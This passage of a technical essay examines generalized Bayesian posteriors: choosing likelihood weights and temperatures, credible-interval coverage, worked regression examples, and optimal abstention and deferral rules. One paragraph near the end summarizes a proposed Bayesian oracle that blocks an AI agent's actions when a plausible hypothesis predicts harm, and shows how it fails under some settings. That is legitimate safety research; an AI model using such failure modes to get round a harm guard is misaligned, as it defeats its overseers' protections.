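The right weight is J/K = 1/2, but it only corrects the interval for θ*, which is a parameter of the wrong model. A Poisson distribution with mean 1 gives a probability of 37% to a count of zero and 1.9% to counts of four or more, while the true probabilities are 50% and 6.25%. With plenty of data, the predictions stay close to the Poisson probabilities whatever τ is. Credible intervals can therefore have perfect coverage while the predictions are badly miscalibrated.

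### Choosing the weight to restore coverage

Analysts do not know J and K in advance, so they must estimate the right weight from the data. Syring and Martin (2015), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, do this with the bootstrap, which imitates new datasets by sampling with replacement from the original one. Their algorithm computes a 95% credible region for each resampled dataset and counts how many of these regions contain the estimate from the original data. It lowers the weight if fewer than 95% do, raises it if more do, and repeats the process until the share is 95%.

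The correction can be very large. In one example, the likelihood treated every pair of measurements as independent, which counted the same information many times, and the algorithm set the weight to 0.015. In simulations of quantile regression with 100 and 400 observations, the algorithm's intervals had 95% coverage. Four alternatives had coverage between 95% and 98%, but their intervals were longer.

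*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) describes three other principled ways to choose the weight and notes that none is designed to achieve a specific property such as coverage. The bootstrap method is, but it is slow because it computes a posterior for many datasets and many weights. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) calculates a weight directly from estimates of J and K. On the prices of 88 houses near Boston, this took 0.2 seconds, compared with 132 seconds for the bootstrap.

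The choice of formula matters, however. Onizuka simulated a regression with four coefficients, whose noise level depended on one input. With 100 observations, an older formula by Lyddon, Holmes and Walker gave an average weight of 22.1, and its 95% regions had 45.3% coverage. Onizuka's formula gave an average weight of 8.4 and 91.9% coverage. The two formulas agree when there is only one parameter or when J and K are proportional.

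Proportionality matters because a single weight can only shrink or stretch the posterior by the same factor in every direction. As Tamano and Tomo (2025), in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, state, it can match the sandwich covariance only if K is a multiple of the curvature matrix. Onizuka's two-parameter example makes the problem easy to see. The analyst estimates two means and assumes that both kinds of measurement have a variance of 1, but the second really has a variance of 5. The first mean needs a weight of 1 and the second needs 1/5:

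| Weight | Coverage for the first mean | Coverage for the second mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 62% |
| 0.6 (the older formula) | 99% | 74% |
| 1/3 (Onizuka's formula) | 99.9% | 87% |
| 1/5 | over 99.9% | 95% |

No single weight gives 95% coverage for both means. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa, 2026) speeds up the bootstrap method by randomly reweighting the observations and reusing posterior samples. With several parameters, the method aims for the right coverage on average, and Sugasawa warns that this does not ensure the right coverage for each parameter. For these two means, a weight of about 0.28 would give average coverage of 95%, with almost 100% for the first and 90% for the second.

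Tamano and Tomo avoid this limitation by rescaling the posterior samples with a matrix so that their covariance matches an estimate of the sandwich covariance. In a simulated regression with 500 observations in 100 groups, they varied the weight from 0.01 to 100. Coverage of the uncorrected 95% intervals fell from 100% to 10.5%, while coverage of the corrected intervals stayed between 96.5% and 97%. Coverage here is how often the intervals contained 0.82, the best-fitting value of the coefficient under a penalty that pulls it towards zero. The corrected intervals were only about 0.19 wide and would almost never have contained 2, the coefficient that generated the data.

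Wang and colleagues propose a method that needs no weight and works with the equations that define the best-fitting parameter. Its posterior has the sandwich covariance when there are enough data. They compare it with a generalised posterior whose loss depends only on the ratios between the probabilities of neighbouring counts. In the Poisson example, the generalised posterior has 43% coverage with a weight of 1 and needs a weight of 1/12. Its best-fitting value is 1.5 instead of 1, so changing the loss changed the value being estimated as well as the posterior's width.

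They also simulated a grid of sites, each in one of three states, and fitted a model that wrongly left out a general tendency towards one state. With 150 observations and a weight chosen by bootstrap, the generalised posterior had 94.8% coverage. Coverage was 99.8% with a quarter of that weight and 67.8% with four times that weight.

The goal of all these methods is to cover a parameter. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, treat prediction as a separate goal with its own criterion. Both criteria use held-out data. To cover the best-fitting parameter, they favour weights that give the held-out observations a high joint probability. For prediction, they score each held-out observation separately. The two criteria can favour different weights, and the prediction criterion is more useful for a system that abstains according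 to its predicted probabilities.

### Which results apply to neural networks

The two theorems about forecasts hold for networks of any size because they concern predictions rather than individual weights. But the first requires an exact posterior and a task that could plausibly have come from the prior, and Dawid's theorem describes only what a forecaster must expect.

The theory behind the sandwich covariance assumes a single best-fitting parameter value in the region of interest and an invertible matrix J. Neural networks normally have neither. Reordering the 512 units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output, so every good setting of the weights has 512! equivalents. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it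 doesn't change the output either. The loss stays constant under this rescaling, so J has no inverse, and an interval for the "true" value of one of these weights would be meaningless. Tamano and Tomo leave such models to future work, along with models whose number of parameters grows with the data.

A network's probability of disease for a particular photograph is still well defined, and one could try to calibrate its interval by bootstrap. But Syring and Martin used 200 resampled datasets in their regression example, and the same method could require computing 200 posteriors of a ResNet50 for each likelihood weight tried. Sugasawa's shortcut works only if the reused samples represent the new posterior well, which seems doubtful with 25 million network parameters.

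IVON's formula for the variance of each weight contains nothing that corresponds to K, so there is no general reason to expect the resulting spread to match how much the predictions would change if the network were trained on a different sample of patients.

### Whether a prior over weights can express a belief

The remaining dispute is about the Gaussian prior over weights, which researchers use without believing it. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) reply in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that nobody needs to believe it, because what matters is the distribution over functions that the prior and the network's architecture produce together. All 512! reorderings of a hidden layer's 512 units represent the same function, so they cause no difficulty at this level. A Gaussian prior that looks arbitrary for individual weights could still give sensible probabilities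 to the functions the network can represent.

Wilson and Izmailov illustrate this with a graph of monthly airline passenger numbers, which one could fit with a straight line, a cubic or a polynomial with ten thousand terms. Most audiences choose one of the first two, for fear of overfitting. Wilson and Izmailov argue that the third best reflects what people believe, because hardly anyone thinks the true curve is exactly a line or a cubic. A good prior should allow every function that one considers possible and give more probability to the likely ones. In the polynomial, the prior on the coefficients has to determine which functions get more probability. For images, the network's convolutional structure does much of this.

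Bayesian neural networks can fit a set of photographs whose labels have been shuffled, but the marginal likelihood p(D) is much higher for the correct labels than for the shuffled ones. This is some evidence that the prior over functions favours real patterns over noise.

This is a good answer to the complaint that individual weights have no meaning. It also makes the question of belief easier to investigate, since one can draw networks from the prior and check whether their behaviour is plausible. But giving real labels a higher probability than shuffled ones is an easy test that many different priors would pass. Calibration depends on the actual probabilities a prior gives to different functions, so two priors that both pass could produce different levels of confidence after ten thousand photographs.

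Wilson and Izmailov argue that averaging over the posterior helps most when many different settings of the weights fit the data, as is usually the case for large networks. But this is also when the prior has the most influence on how the posterior divides its probability among the functions that fit. They also say that an accurate predictive distribution requires neither samples from the posterior nor a faithful approximation to it, and they recommend deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. This supports using the averaged prediction, but gives much less reason to treat the spread between the networks as a measure of anyone's beliefs.

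## A calculation of how loss, temperature and prior change abstentions

A linear regression with two weights has an exact posterior, so one can see what each setting does to the spread without any error from approximate inference. Suppose that a measurement y at the input (x₁, x₂) follows

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise

where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and precision α, which is 1 to begin with. All 99 training measurements are at the input (1, 0), so they contain a lot of information about w₁ and none about w₂.

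The posterior is Gaussian too. Its precision is α + 99τ for w₁, where the data add to the prior, and only α for w₂. The spread, here the variance of the output across posterior draws, is therefore

spread = x₁²/(α + 99τ) + x₂²/α

A posterior temperature T multiplies the whole expression by T.

The model now gets two new inputs, A = (8, 0) and B = (0, 0.7). A is eight times as far out as the training inputs, so it multiplies any error in w₁ by eight. The output at B depends only on w₂. With τ, α and T all equal to 1, the spread is 64/100 = 0.64 at A and 0.49 at B, so a system that abstains when the spread is above 0.5 will abstain on A and answer B. The other rows of the table change one setting at a time.

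| Setting | Spread at A | Spread at B | Abstains on (threshold 0.5) | Larger spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1, α = 1, T = 1 | 0.64 | 0.49 | A | A |
| τ = 10 | 0.065 | 0.49 | Neither | B |
| α = 0.5 | 0.643 | 0.98 | Both | B |
| T = 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.049 | Neither | A |

Raising τ to 10 cuts the spread at A to about a tenth but doesn't change the spread at B, because there are no measurements of w₂ to weight more heavily. Halving the prior precision doubles the spread at B and barely changes it at A, where the data far outweigh the prior. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.1 divides both spreads by ten.

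The order of A and B is also fragile. It reverses if τ exceeds 1.31 or if the prior's standard deviation increases by more than 14%, and few people could justify a prior on a network's weights that precisely.

### Changing τ by accident

Multiplying the loss by a constant is the same as changing τ, so τ can be changed by accident. For noise with variance 1, the negative log-likelihood is half the squared error, plus a constant. Leaving out the half sets τ to 2, which lowers the spread at A to 0.32, below B's 0.49, and reverses their order. Averaging the loss over the 99 measurements instead of summing it sets τ to 1/99, which raises the spread at A to 32.

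The assumed noise variance works in the same way. If the analyst assumes a variance of 4, the squared error counts for a quarter as much, which gives the same posterior as τ = 1/4. The spread at A is then 2.5.

These changes do not alter the prior. Multiplying the loss and the prior's penalty by the same constant changes T, as with λ in the IVON optimiser, and keeps A and B in the same order.

### Moving the threshold and altering the order

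At T = 0.1, a threshold of 0.05 restores the original decisions exactly. A developer who chooses the threshold on held-out data would find this value without knowing that the posterior was cooled. At τ = 10, no threshold makes the system answer B and abstain on A.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) makes this distinction for abstaining classifiers in general. It compares each classifier with an ideal one that accepts inputs in order of how likely its answers are to be right, and splits the shortfall into five parts, one of which is the ranking error. At 70% coverage, for example, the ranking error is the accuracy on the 70% of inputs most likely to be answered correctly minus the accuracy on the 70% that the score selects. Only reordering the inputs can reduce this error, so rescaling the score does not help.

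In this regression, changing T always preserves the order of the spreads. Changing τ preserves the order among inputs that differ only in x₁, such as (8, 0) and (7, 0), because their spreads shrink by the same factor. It would also preserve the order if the data were equally informative about both weights. The order changes when some inputs rely on weights that the data determine well and others rely on weights that the data barely constrain. Neural networks are likely to have both kinds, including weights with almost no effect on the training loss.

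### Stated and actual error

The spread estimates the size of the error, and in this regression we can check that estimate exactly. Suppose we draw both weights from the prior with α = 1 and then generate the 99 measurements. The system predicts the posterior mean of the output, and its error is the difference between that prediction and the true noise-free output.

At input A, the prediction is 8 times the average measurement, shrunk slightly towards zero. The shrinkage factor is

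c = 99τ/(α + 99τ)

which is 0.99 for τ = 1 and 0.999 for τ = 10. If the average measurement is 1, the prediction moves from 7.92 to 7.99. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, describe the general pattern. The posterior mean of a tempered linear regression is the ridge regression estimate, which is a least-squares fit with a penalty on squared weights, and raising τ weakens the penalty. With this much data on w₁, the penalty was already weak.

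The error at A comes partly from shrinking the estimate and partly from noise in the average measurement, so its expected square is

64 × [(1 − c)² + c²/99]

This is 0.64 when τ = 1, the same as the stated spread. When τ = 10, it is 0.645, while the stated spread is 0.065. Counting each measurement ten times does not improve the prediction, but it reduces the stated spread to about a tenth of its former value. A 95% interval for the output at A would then contain the true value only 46% of the time.

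At B, the system predicts zero and has an expected squared error of 0.49 under every setting. So at τ = 10, the system would abstain on B before A even though its error at A is larger. With α = 0.5, it also abstains on B first, because the stated spread there is twice the actual error. With T = 0.1, it understates both errors tenfold but still ranks them correctly.

Cooling had a similar effect in Tamano and Tomo's simulated regression. Their weight multiplied both the loss and the penalty, so it acted like 1/T. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 100 cut the average width of the uncorrected 95% intervals from 2.07 to 0.02 but moved the average estimate by less than 0.04.

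The agreement at τ = 1 holds only on average over the α = 1 prior, like the coverage of the credible intervals earlier. If w₂ is 2, the squared error at B is 1.96, and the system should abstain there first. No number of measurements at (1, 0) would reveal this, because the spread at B comes entirely from the prior. The spread at A comes almost entirely from the data and the weight chosen for them.

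### When cooling changes the order

A system that uses the averaged prediction as its score can change its order even when T shrinks every variance by the same factor. Many approximate methods for classification give a Gaussian distribution for the raw score behind each probability. Let its mean be m and its variance v, and turn the raw score into a probability with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, use a classical result for the average:

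average confidence = Φ(m/√(1 + v))

The variance in the denominator pulls the confidence towards one half. How far it pulls depends on both m and v, so two inputs can change places as v shrinks:

| Input | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 2, v = 3 | 0.841 | 0.960 |
| m = 1.2, v = 0 | 0.885 | 0.885 |

At T = 1, the classifier is less confident about the input with the strong but uncertain score. Lowering T removes most of the uncertainty, and below about T = 0.59 this input has the higher confidence. A system that answers only when confidence is above 0.9 would abstain on both inputs at T = 1, but would answer the one with the uncertain score at T = 0.1. The classifier's confidence in that answer is 96%, but if the ordinary posterior is right, the answer is correct 84% of the time.

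The logistic function is more commonly used than Φ, but its average has no exact formula. Mucsányi and colleagues use an approximation that replaces v with about 0.39v, so the order of inputs can change with the logistic function too.

So whether T affects only the threshold depends on the score. In the regression, it makes no difference whether the system uses the spread or the total uncertainty, because the total is the spread plus a constant noise variance of 1. In classification, T can change the order of these two inputs even though it doesn't change the predicted label of either.

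### Why predictive scores miss the problem

Testing the predictions is a poor way to find the right τ in the regression, as new measurements at the ordinary input (1, 0) show. The last column of this table is the average log loss on those measurements minus that of someone who knows the true weights.

| τ | Spread at (1, 0) | Spread at A | Extra log loss at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.092 | 5.9 | 0.0095 |
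| 1 | 0.010 | 0.64 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.065 | 0.0050 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0065 | 0.0050 |

Changing τ from 1 to 100 changes the spread by a factor of almost a hundred but leaves the loss the same to four decimal places. The noise has a variance of 1, so it makes little difference whether the system adds 0.01 or 0.0001 for its uncertainty about w₁. The correct value, τ = 1, is slightly better on average, but for about half of all training sets τ = 10 would give a lower loss, even with unlimited test data at (1, 0). A larger τ shrinks the estimate less, which helps whenever noise has pulled the average measurement towards zero.

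*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2025) proves that this insensitivity is general. The proof assumes that parameters close to the best-fitting value θ* give similar predictions, and that the posterior concentrates, meaning nearly all of its probability ends up in a shrinking region around θ*. Parameters inside the region then give almost the same predictions, and those outside have too little probability to affect the posterior predictive.

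The proof turns this into a bound on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For every τ in a fixed range, the distance between the posterior predictive and the prediction from the single best fit is at most

2 × max{ε + exp(−Cnτε²/M), ν}

where n is the number of observations, ε measures the size of the region, ν measures how close the best fit is to θ*, and C and M are positive quantities that depend on the model. The weight τ appears only in the exponential term, which vanishes as n grows.

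The theorem holds even when the model is wrong. McLatchie and colleagues simulated datasets from a Gaussian, from a distribution with heavier tails than the model allowed, and from a regression in which half the outcomes were unrelated to the inputs. They varied τ from 0.01 to 100. In each case, as the datasets grew, τ came to have almost no effect on the distance from the true distribution. When the model was wrong, the distance levelled off above zero.

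This is why changing τ corrected the credible interval in the earlier example but could not correct the Poisson predictions. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) similarly concludes that, for much larger classes of models, the tempered and ordinary posteriors concentrate on the same parameters whatever the weight, provided both are consistent.

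In small samples, the choice of τ can affect predictions. If a coin that usually lands heads gives tails on its first three tosses, the best single fit predicts tails on every future toss, and any finite τ with a sensible prior does better. McLatchie and colleagues found that τ still affected predictions for some datasets of 100 coin tosses. A small τ also helps when data are scarce and the prior is centred on the truth. A posterior with weight τ concentrates roughly as if it had nτ observations, so with τ = 0.01 it needs 10,000 observations to concentrate as much as an ordinary posterior (τ = 1) does with 100.

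### What happens when software tunes τ

To test choosing τ by predictive score, Ray and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets from a linear regression and, for each one, chose the τ that best predicted each observation from all the others. When the model was correct, the chosen τ was effectively infinite for about half of the large datasets. An infinite τ puts the whole posterior on the best fit, which leaves no spread in anything the data inform. In the two-weight regression, the spread for input A would be zero, so the system would never abstain on it.

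They also tried a model that left out a relevant variable. The chosen τ then fell towards zero roughly as 1/n, too fast for the theorem of McLatchie and colleagues to apply. The missing variable had raised the real noise variance from 1 to 2, but the model still fixed it at 1, so the predictions could widen only if the posterior did. The resulting spread made up for the missing noise and would not shrink with more observations.

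Real data gave a result similar to the one from the correct model. Ray and colleagues fitted three regressions to subsamples of a US survey of 28,155 men's wages, and the criterion gave an infinite τ for all three. The posterior means were stable from one subsample to the next. A posterior with no spread can predict well on ordinary inputs, so good predictions on those inputs are no evidence that the spread is right.

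A test on inputs like A would distinguish τ = 1 from τ = 10 more easily. At A, the difference in average log loss between them is 0.057, about 900 times the difference at (1, 0). But such inputs may be rare in a test set that resembles the training data, and an average over the whole set would then mostly reflect the ordinary cases.

### A check that cannot see τ

In *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, Zafar and Nicholls (2024) proposed a different way to choose τ. For each candidate value, they draw parameters from the posterior and use them to generate artificial datasets. They compute the log-likelihood of each artificial dataset under the parameters that generated it, and the log-likelihood of the real data under the posterior mean. If fewer than 10% of the artificial datasets have a lower log-likelihood than the real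 data, they reject that τ. They use the smallest τ that passes.

The method was developed for a model of how word meanings change over time. On five subsets of texts containing the word "bank", it gave τ = 0.4 every time, and with that value the model identified the intended meaning more accurately than with τ = 1. Its developers also tried it on simple linear models and reported that it was not useful there.

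*When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) explains why, using a linear regression with known noise variance and a flat prior. For every τ, the posterior mean is the least-squares fit, so the log-likelihood of the real data is the same. Each artificial dataset differs from the predictions of its own parameters only by noise, and the distribution of that noise doesn't depend on τ either. The check therefore accepts all values of τ or none.

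The two-weight regression has an informative prior, which brings back a slight dependence on τ. If the average measurement is 1, raising τ from 1 to 10 changes the sum of squared residuals by about 0.01, out of about 98. The share of artificial datasets with a lower log-likelihood changes by about 0.03 percentage points, while the spread at A changes tenfold.

With unknown noise variance and a standard uninformative prior, the result varies with τ, but Le proves that it does not depend on the data. The sample size and the number of weights determine the choice of τ. In Le's simulations with 80 observations, the check always selected 0.1, the smallest value available. The resulting 90% predictive intervals contained 97% to 99% of new outcomes and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those with τ = 1.

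Choosing τ on held-out data kept the coverage in these simulations close to 90%. That is useful for predicting outcomes but is a weak test of the spread, because noise accounts for most of the interval's width. At (1, 0) in the two-weight regression, the interval for a new measurement is less than half a percent narrower with τ = 10 than with τ = 1.

Le's exact results cover only Gaussian linear models with these priors, and they do not contradict the findings on word meanings. However, Le warns that a check is not a reliable guide to τ just because its result depends on the data.

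### Whether the theorem carries over to neural networks

McLatchie and colleagues write that it is unclear how their results apply to models in which different parameter values give the same predictions, and that Bayesian neural networks never meet the assumptions behind those results. They still see a connection with the "cold posterior effect", in which networks predict better with a sharpened posterior than with the ordinary one, and they suggest that a similar theorem might hold under much weaker conditions.

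The connection is only partial, because the theorem would explain why sharpening does no harm but not why it would improve predictions. The theorem also concerns only τ, whereas cooling changes the influence of the prior as well.

The assumption of concentration fails at input B. The posterior for w₂ never concentrates, however many measurements someone collects at (1, 0), so the prediction always depends on the prior. With T = 1, the variance of the predicted measurement is 1 + 0.49/α. If α = 1, lowering T to 0.1 cuts that variance from 1.49 to 1.05. If a network has many poorly determined directions that affect its outputs on new inputs, the choice of temperature or prior could change both its predictions and their spread, even after training on millions of examples.

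## Which uncertainty should trigger abstention in theory

Suppose a system knows the true probability of every label for an input x. It can give an answer a, with expected loss E[ℓ(y, a) | x], or abstain at a fixed cost c. Each decision affects only its own input, so the system minimises its total cost by taking the cheaper option every time. It should abstain if even the best answer costs more than abstaining:

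min over a of E[ℓ(y, a) | x] > c

Under Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, a system abstains when its best answer has a higher expected loss than abstaining. If every error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.1, the expected loss of the best answer is one minus the probability of the most likely label. The system should therefore answer when that probability is at least 0.9.

| Probability of disease | Best answer | Expected cost of answering | Decision |
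|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Diseased | 0.03 | Answer |
| 0.85 | Diseased | 0.15 | Abstain |
| 0.5 | Either | 0.5 | Abstain |
| 0.04 | Healthy | 0.04 | Answer |

We only need to know whether the probability is below 0.1, above 0.9 or in between, not its exact value (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020).

Unequal costs change these limits. If missing a disease costs 20 and a false alarm still costs 1, the expected cost of answering "healthy" is 20 times the probability of disease. The system should then answer "healthy" only if that probability is at most 0.5%, and "diseased" if it is at least 90%. It would abstain on the last eye in the table, which has a 96% predicted probability of being healthy, but answer "diseased" for another eye with a 91% predicted probability of disease, which a system with a single confidence threshold cannot do.

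A clinic may find it hard to say how bad an abstention is compared with a misdiagnosis. It could instead aim for the highest coverage with at most 5% errors, or the fewest errors at 80% coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that these aims lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. The system accepts inputs whose expected loss is below a threshold, and only the threshold depends on the aim. Any score that ranks inputs in the same order as their expected loss can be used in its place.

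The abstention threshold can be far from the target error rate. Suppose 60% of inputs have a 2% chance of error, 20% have an 8% chance and 20% have a 40% chance. Accepting the first two groups gives 80% coverage and a 3.5% error rate. Because the 5% limit applies to the average over all accepted inputs, the model can also accept about a sixth of the hardest group, chosen at random, which raises coverage to 83%. The threshold is then an error probability of 40%, eight times the target. With an abstention cost of 0.1, Chow's rule would reject the entire hardest group.

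### Comparing the model with an expert

Chow's rule charges the same price for every abstention. But an expert who takes over a deferred case may be wrong too. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) therefore adds the classifier's loss on the inputs it keeps to the expert's loss on the rest. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, include a cost c for each consultation and give the optimal rule for a fixed classifier, which is to defer when

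E[loss of the model − loss of the expert | x] ≥ c

If errors cost 1 and asking costs 0.1, the expert must be at least ten percentage points more likely to be right:

| Eye | Model is right | Expert is right | Gain from asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 72% | 0.02 | Keep |
| 2 | 88% | 99% | 0.11 | Defer |

A rule that uses only the model's confidence would send eye 1 to the expert before eye 2. That order is right if the expert is equally accurate on every input. If the expert's error rate is always 5%, for instance, the system should defer whenever its own expected error is at least 15%. But experts often specialise, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) notes that they may know things the classifier does not. A doctor who knows the patient's eye pressure can be more accurate than the best possible reading of the photograph.

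With several experts, the system adds each expert's fee to that expert's expected loss and picks the lowest total. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends this rule to extra information the system can buy for an expert. The information is worth buying if it lowers the expected loss by more than its price. If a pressure reading costs 0.01 and cuts an expert's error rate from 8% to 4%, the system should pay for it whenever it consults that expert.

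Soen and colleagues also derive the deferral rule from a penalised loss like the one behind Bayes' rule. They look for the distribution over inputs on which the model does best, with a Kullback-Leibler penalty for moving away from the real distribution. The solution multiplies the frequency of each input by exp(−expected loss/γ), where γ is the weight of the penalty and acts as a temperature. They do the same for the expert and defer when the ratio of the model's distribution to the expert's is low. With the same γ for both, the ratio depends only on the difference between the two expected losses, so γ changes the threshold on that difference but not the order of the inputs. The penalised loss produces a good decision rule even though its minimiser is not a belief.

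### What a Bayesian should compare with the cost

A real system does not know the true probabilities. If it has a posterior over weights, the expected loss of an answer a is

E[ℓ(y, a) | x, D] = ∫ E[ℓ(y, a) | x, w] p(w | D) dw

For a given answer, the right-hand side is the average loss under the posterior predictive. Its lowest value across answers is the total uncertainty, so the Bayesian version of Chow's rule abstains when total uncertainty exceeds c. Posterior spread affects this decision only by changing the averaged prediction. If one network gives a 99% probability of disease and another gives 61%, the average is 80%, and the system should abstain if c is 0.1.

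A rule that abstains based only on the spread of the networks' predictions can lead to the wrong decision. If every network gives a probability of 0.5, the spread is zero, so the model answers, with an expected loss of 0.5 instead of the 0.1 from abstaining.

### When spread is the right score

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, show that spread is optimal for a different aim. They compare the system with an ideal predictor that knows the true weights, and so the true probability of each label, but not the label itself. The system's penalty is its regret (its own loss minus the ideal predictor's loss) if it answers, and a fixed amount if it abstains. Their theorem states that the system minimises its expected penalty by giving the usual Bayesian answer when its expected regret is at most that fixed amount, and abstaining otherwise.

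The proof first shows that the answer that minimises expected regret also minimises expected loss, because the ideal predictor's loss does not depend on what the system answers. It then compares that answer's expected regret with the penalty for abstaining on each input, and the system abstains when the penalty is smaller.

What counts as spread depends on the loss:

| Loss | Total uncertainty | Expected regret |
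|---|---|---|
| Squared | Var[y \| x, D] | Var_w(E[y \| x, w]) |
| Cross-entropy | Entropy of p(y \| x, D) | E_w[KL(p(y \| x, w) ‖ p(y \| x, D))] |
| Counting errors | 1 − max p(y \| x, D) | E_w[max p(y \| x, w)] − max p(y \| x, D) |

The subscript w denotes an average or variance over the posterior. The expected regret is the variance of the networks' mean predictions for squared loss, and the mutual information for cross-entropy (log loss). In each row, total uncertainty minus expected regret is the ideal predictor's expected loss, averaged over the posterior.

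The variance of a classifier's outputs, the score used in the glaucoma study, is therefore the expected regret for squared loss, but it can be a poor guide to regret measured in diagnostic errors. Two networks with outputs of 0.3 and 0.7 have a variance of 0.04, and so do two networks with outputs of 0.6 and 1. The first pair give different diagnoses, and knowing which network is right would raise expected accuracy from 50% to 70%. The second pair both diagnose disease, so the expected regret in errors is zero.

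Franc and Paplham compare the two rules on a regression whose noise variance, 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)², grows from left to right. The ten training inputs are drawn from a standard Gaussian. One rule abstains when total uncertainty exceeds 2, and the other when spread exceeds 1. At x = 0, the noise variance alone is 2.66, so the total-uncertainty rule abstains. Nearby training examples keep the spread to about 0.3, so the spread rule answers. The noise variance exceeds 2 for every x above −1.1, which covers about 87% of inputs, so the total-uncertainty rule would abstain on all of them however much training data was added.

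The two rules can also disagree in the opposite direction. With a noise variance of 0.3 and a spread of 1.2, the total is 1.5, so the total-uncertainty rule answers while the spread rule abstains. This happens only because the two limits differ. Total uncertainty is never smaller than the spread, so if the limits were equal, the spread rule would answer every input that the total-uncertainty rule answers.

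The regret rule is also the deferral rule when the expert is an ideal predictor that sees only what the model sees, because the difference between the model's expected loss and the expert's is then exactly the expected regret. Sending this expert a photograph that looks equally like a healthy and a diseased eye would not help, since the expert would also have to guess. A real doctor may do worse than the ideal predictor by making mistakes, or better by examining the patient, so neither expected regret nor total uncertainty is automatically the right score for deferral. A system that withholds an answer without passing the case on should use total uncertainty.

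Franc and Paplham tested the rules on 3,000 simulated cubic regressions at each of several training-set sizes. The spread rule had the lowest regret at every size. With few examples, the total-uncertainty rule did almost as well, because ignorance made up most of the total. With more data, noise made up most of it and the gap widened. The simulation used exact posteriors, drew the true curves from the prior and scored the rules by regret, so it confirms the theorem but is not evidence about trained networks.

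### Whose expectations the proofs use

Both optimality results average over the model's own joint distribution of weights, training data, inputs and labels. They assume that this distribution is correct, as did the result that an exact posterior is calibrated when the true weights are drawn from the prior. If the prior, likelihood or posterior is wrong, the system minimises an expected loss that differs from its true expected loss.

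The two-weight regression shows how far the stated spread can understate regret. At input A with τ = 10, the stated spread is 0.065, but the actual expected squared error, which is the regret for squared loss, is 0.645. A system with a regret limit of 0.1 would answer at A, though its expected regret is more than six times the limit. The stated total uncertainty is also too low, but by a much smaller factor, at 1.065 instead of 1.645.

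Errors in total uncertainty are also easier to find, because a labelled test case is enough to measure the loss of the system's answer. Measuring the regret would require knowing what the ideal predictor would have answered, which nobody knows.

When errors and abstentions carry fixed penalties, the total-uncertainty rule requires only that the model's confidence be calibrated, even if its joint distribution is wrong. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for abstaining. If 93% of the answers given with 93% confidence are correct, answering those cases incurs an average penalty of 0.07, which is less than the penalty for abstaining. The same reasoning applies at every level of confidence, so Chow's threshold is the best one to apply to confidence, whether or not the probabilities express anybody's beliefs. A different score might still separate the 7% of wrong answers from the rest.

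*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes blocking an AI system's action if any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives too high a probability of harm. If hypotheses with 90% of the posterior put the risk at 1% and one with the other 10% puts it at 50%, the average is 5.9%, but the rule uses 50%. A hypothesis counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest risk among the plausible hypotheses. This guarantee holds for one fixed truth rather than on average over the prior, but it requires the true hypothesis to be in a countable set and have positive prior weight, and α to be smaller than δ times that weight. Nobody knows the weight in practice. In an experiment with 1,024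 hypotheses of equal prior weight, a 95% guarantee would require α to be below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the rule blocked almost every action, and with large values it usually underestimated the harm of dangerous ones. A Gaussian prior over a network's weights gives every exact setting a probability of zero, so the guarantee does not apply to it directly.

### Objections to mutual information

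Mutual information is the usual measure of spread in classification, but critics say it does not measure ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues showed that it is only 0.28 bits when every probability is equally plausible. They add that it changes when a belief shifts without getting wider or narrower. It is 0.039 bits for a belief spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, but 0.043 bits for one spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85. They conclude that it measures conflict between hypotheses rather than lack of knowledge.

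Franc and Paplham reply that the axioms behind this criticism may not suit abstention. Under log loss, mutual information equals the expected regret, which explains the puzzling values. Someone who thinks every probability equally plausible should forecast 0.5, with an expected loss of 1 bit. Someone who knew the true probability would still lose 0.72 bits on average, since most of the possible probabilities leave the outcome in doubt. Complete ignorance of the probability therefore adds only 0.28 bits to the expected loss. If the probability must instead be either 0 or 1, knowing which would remove the full 1 bit of expected loss.

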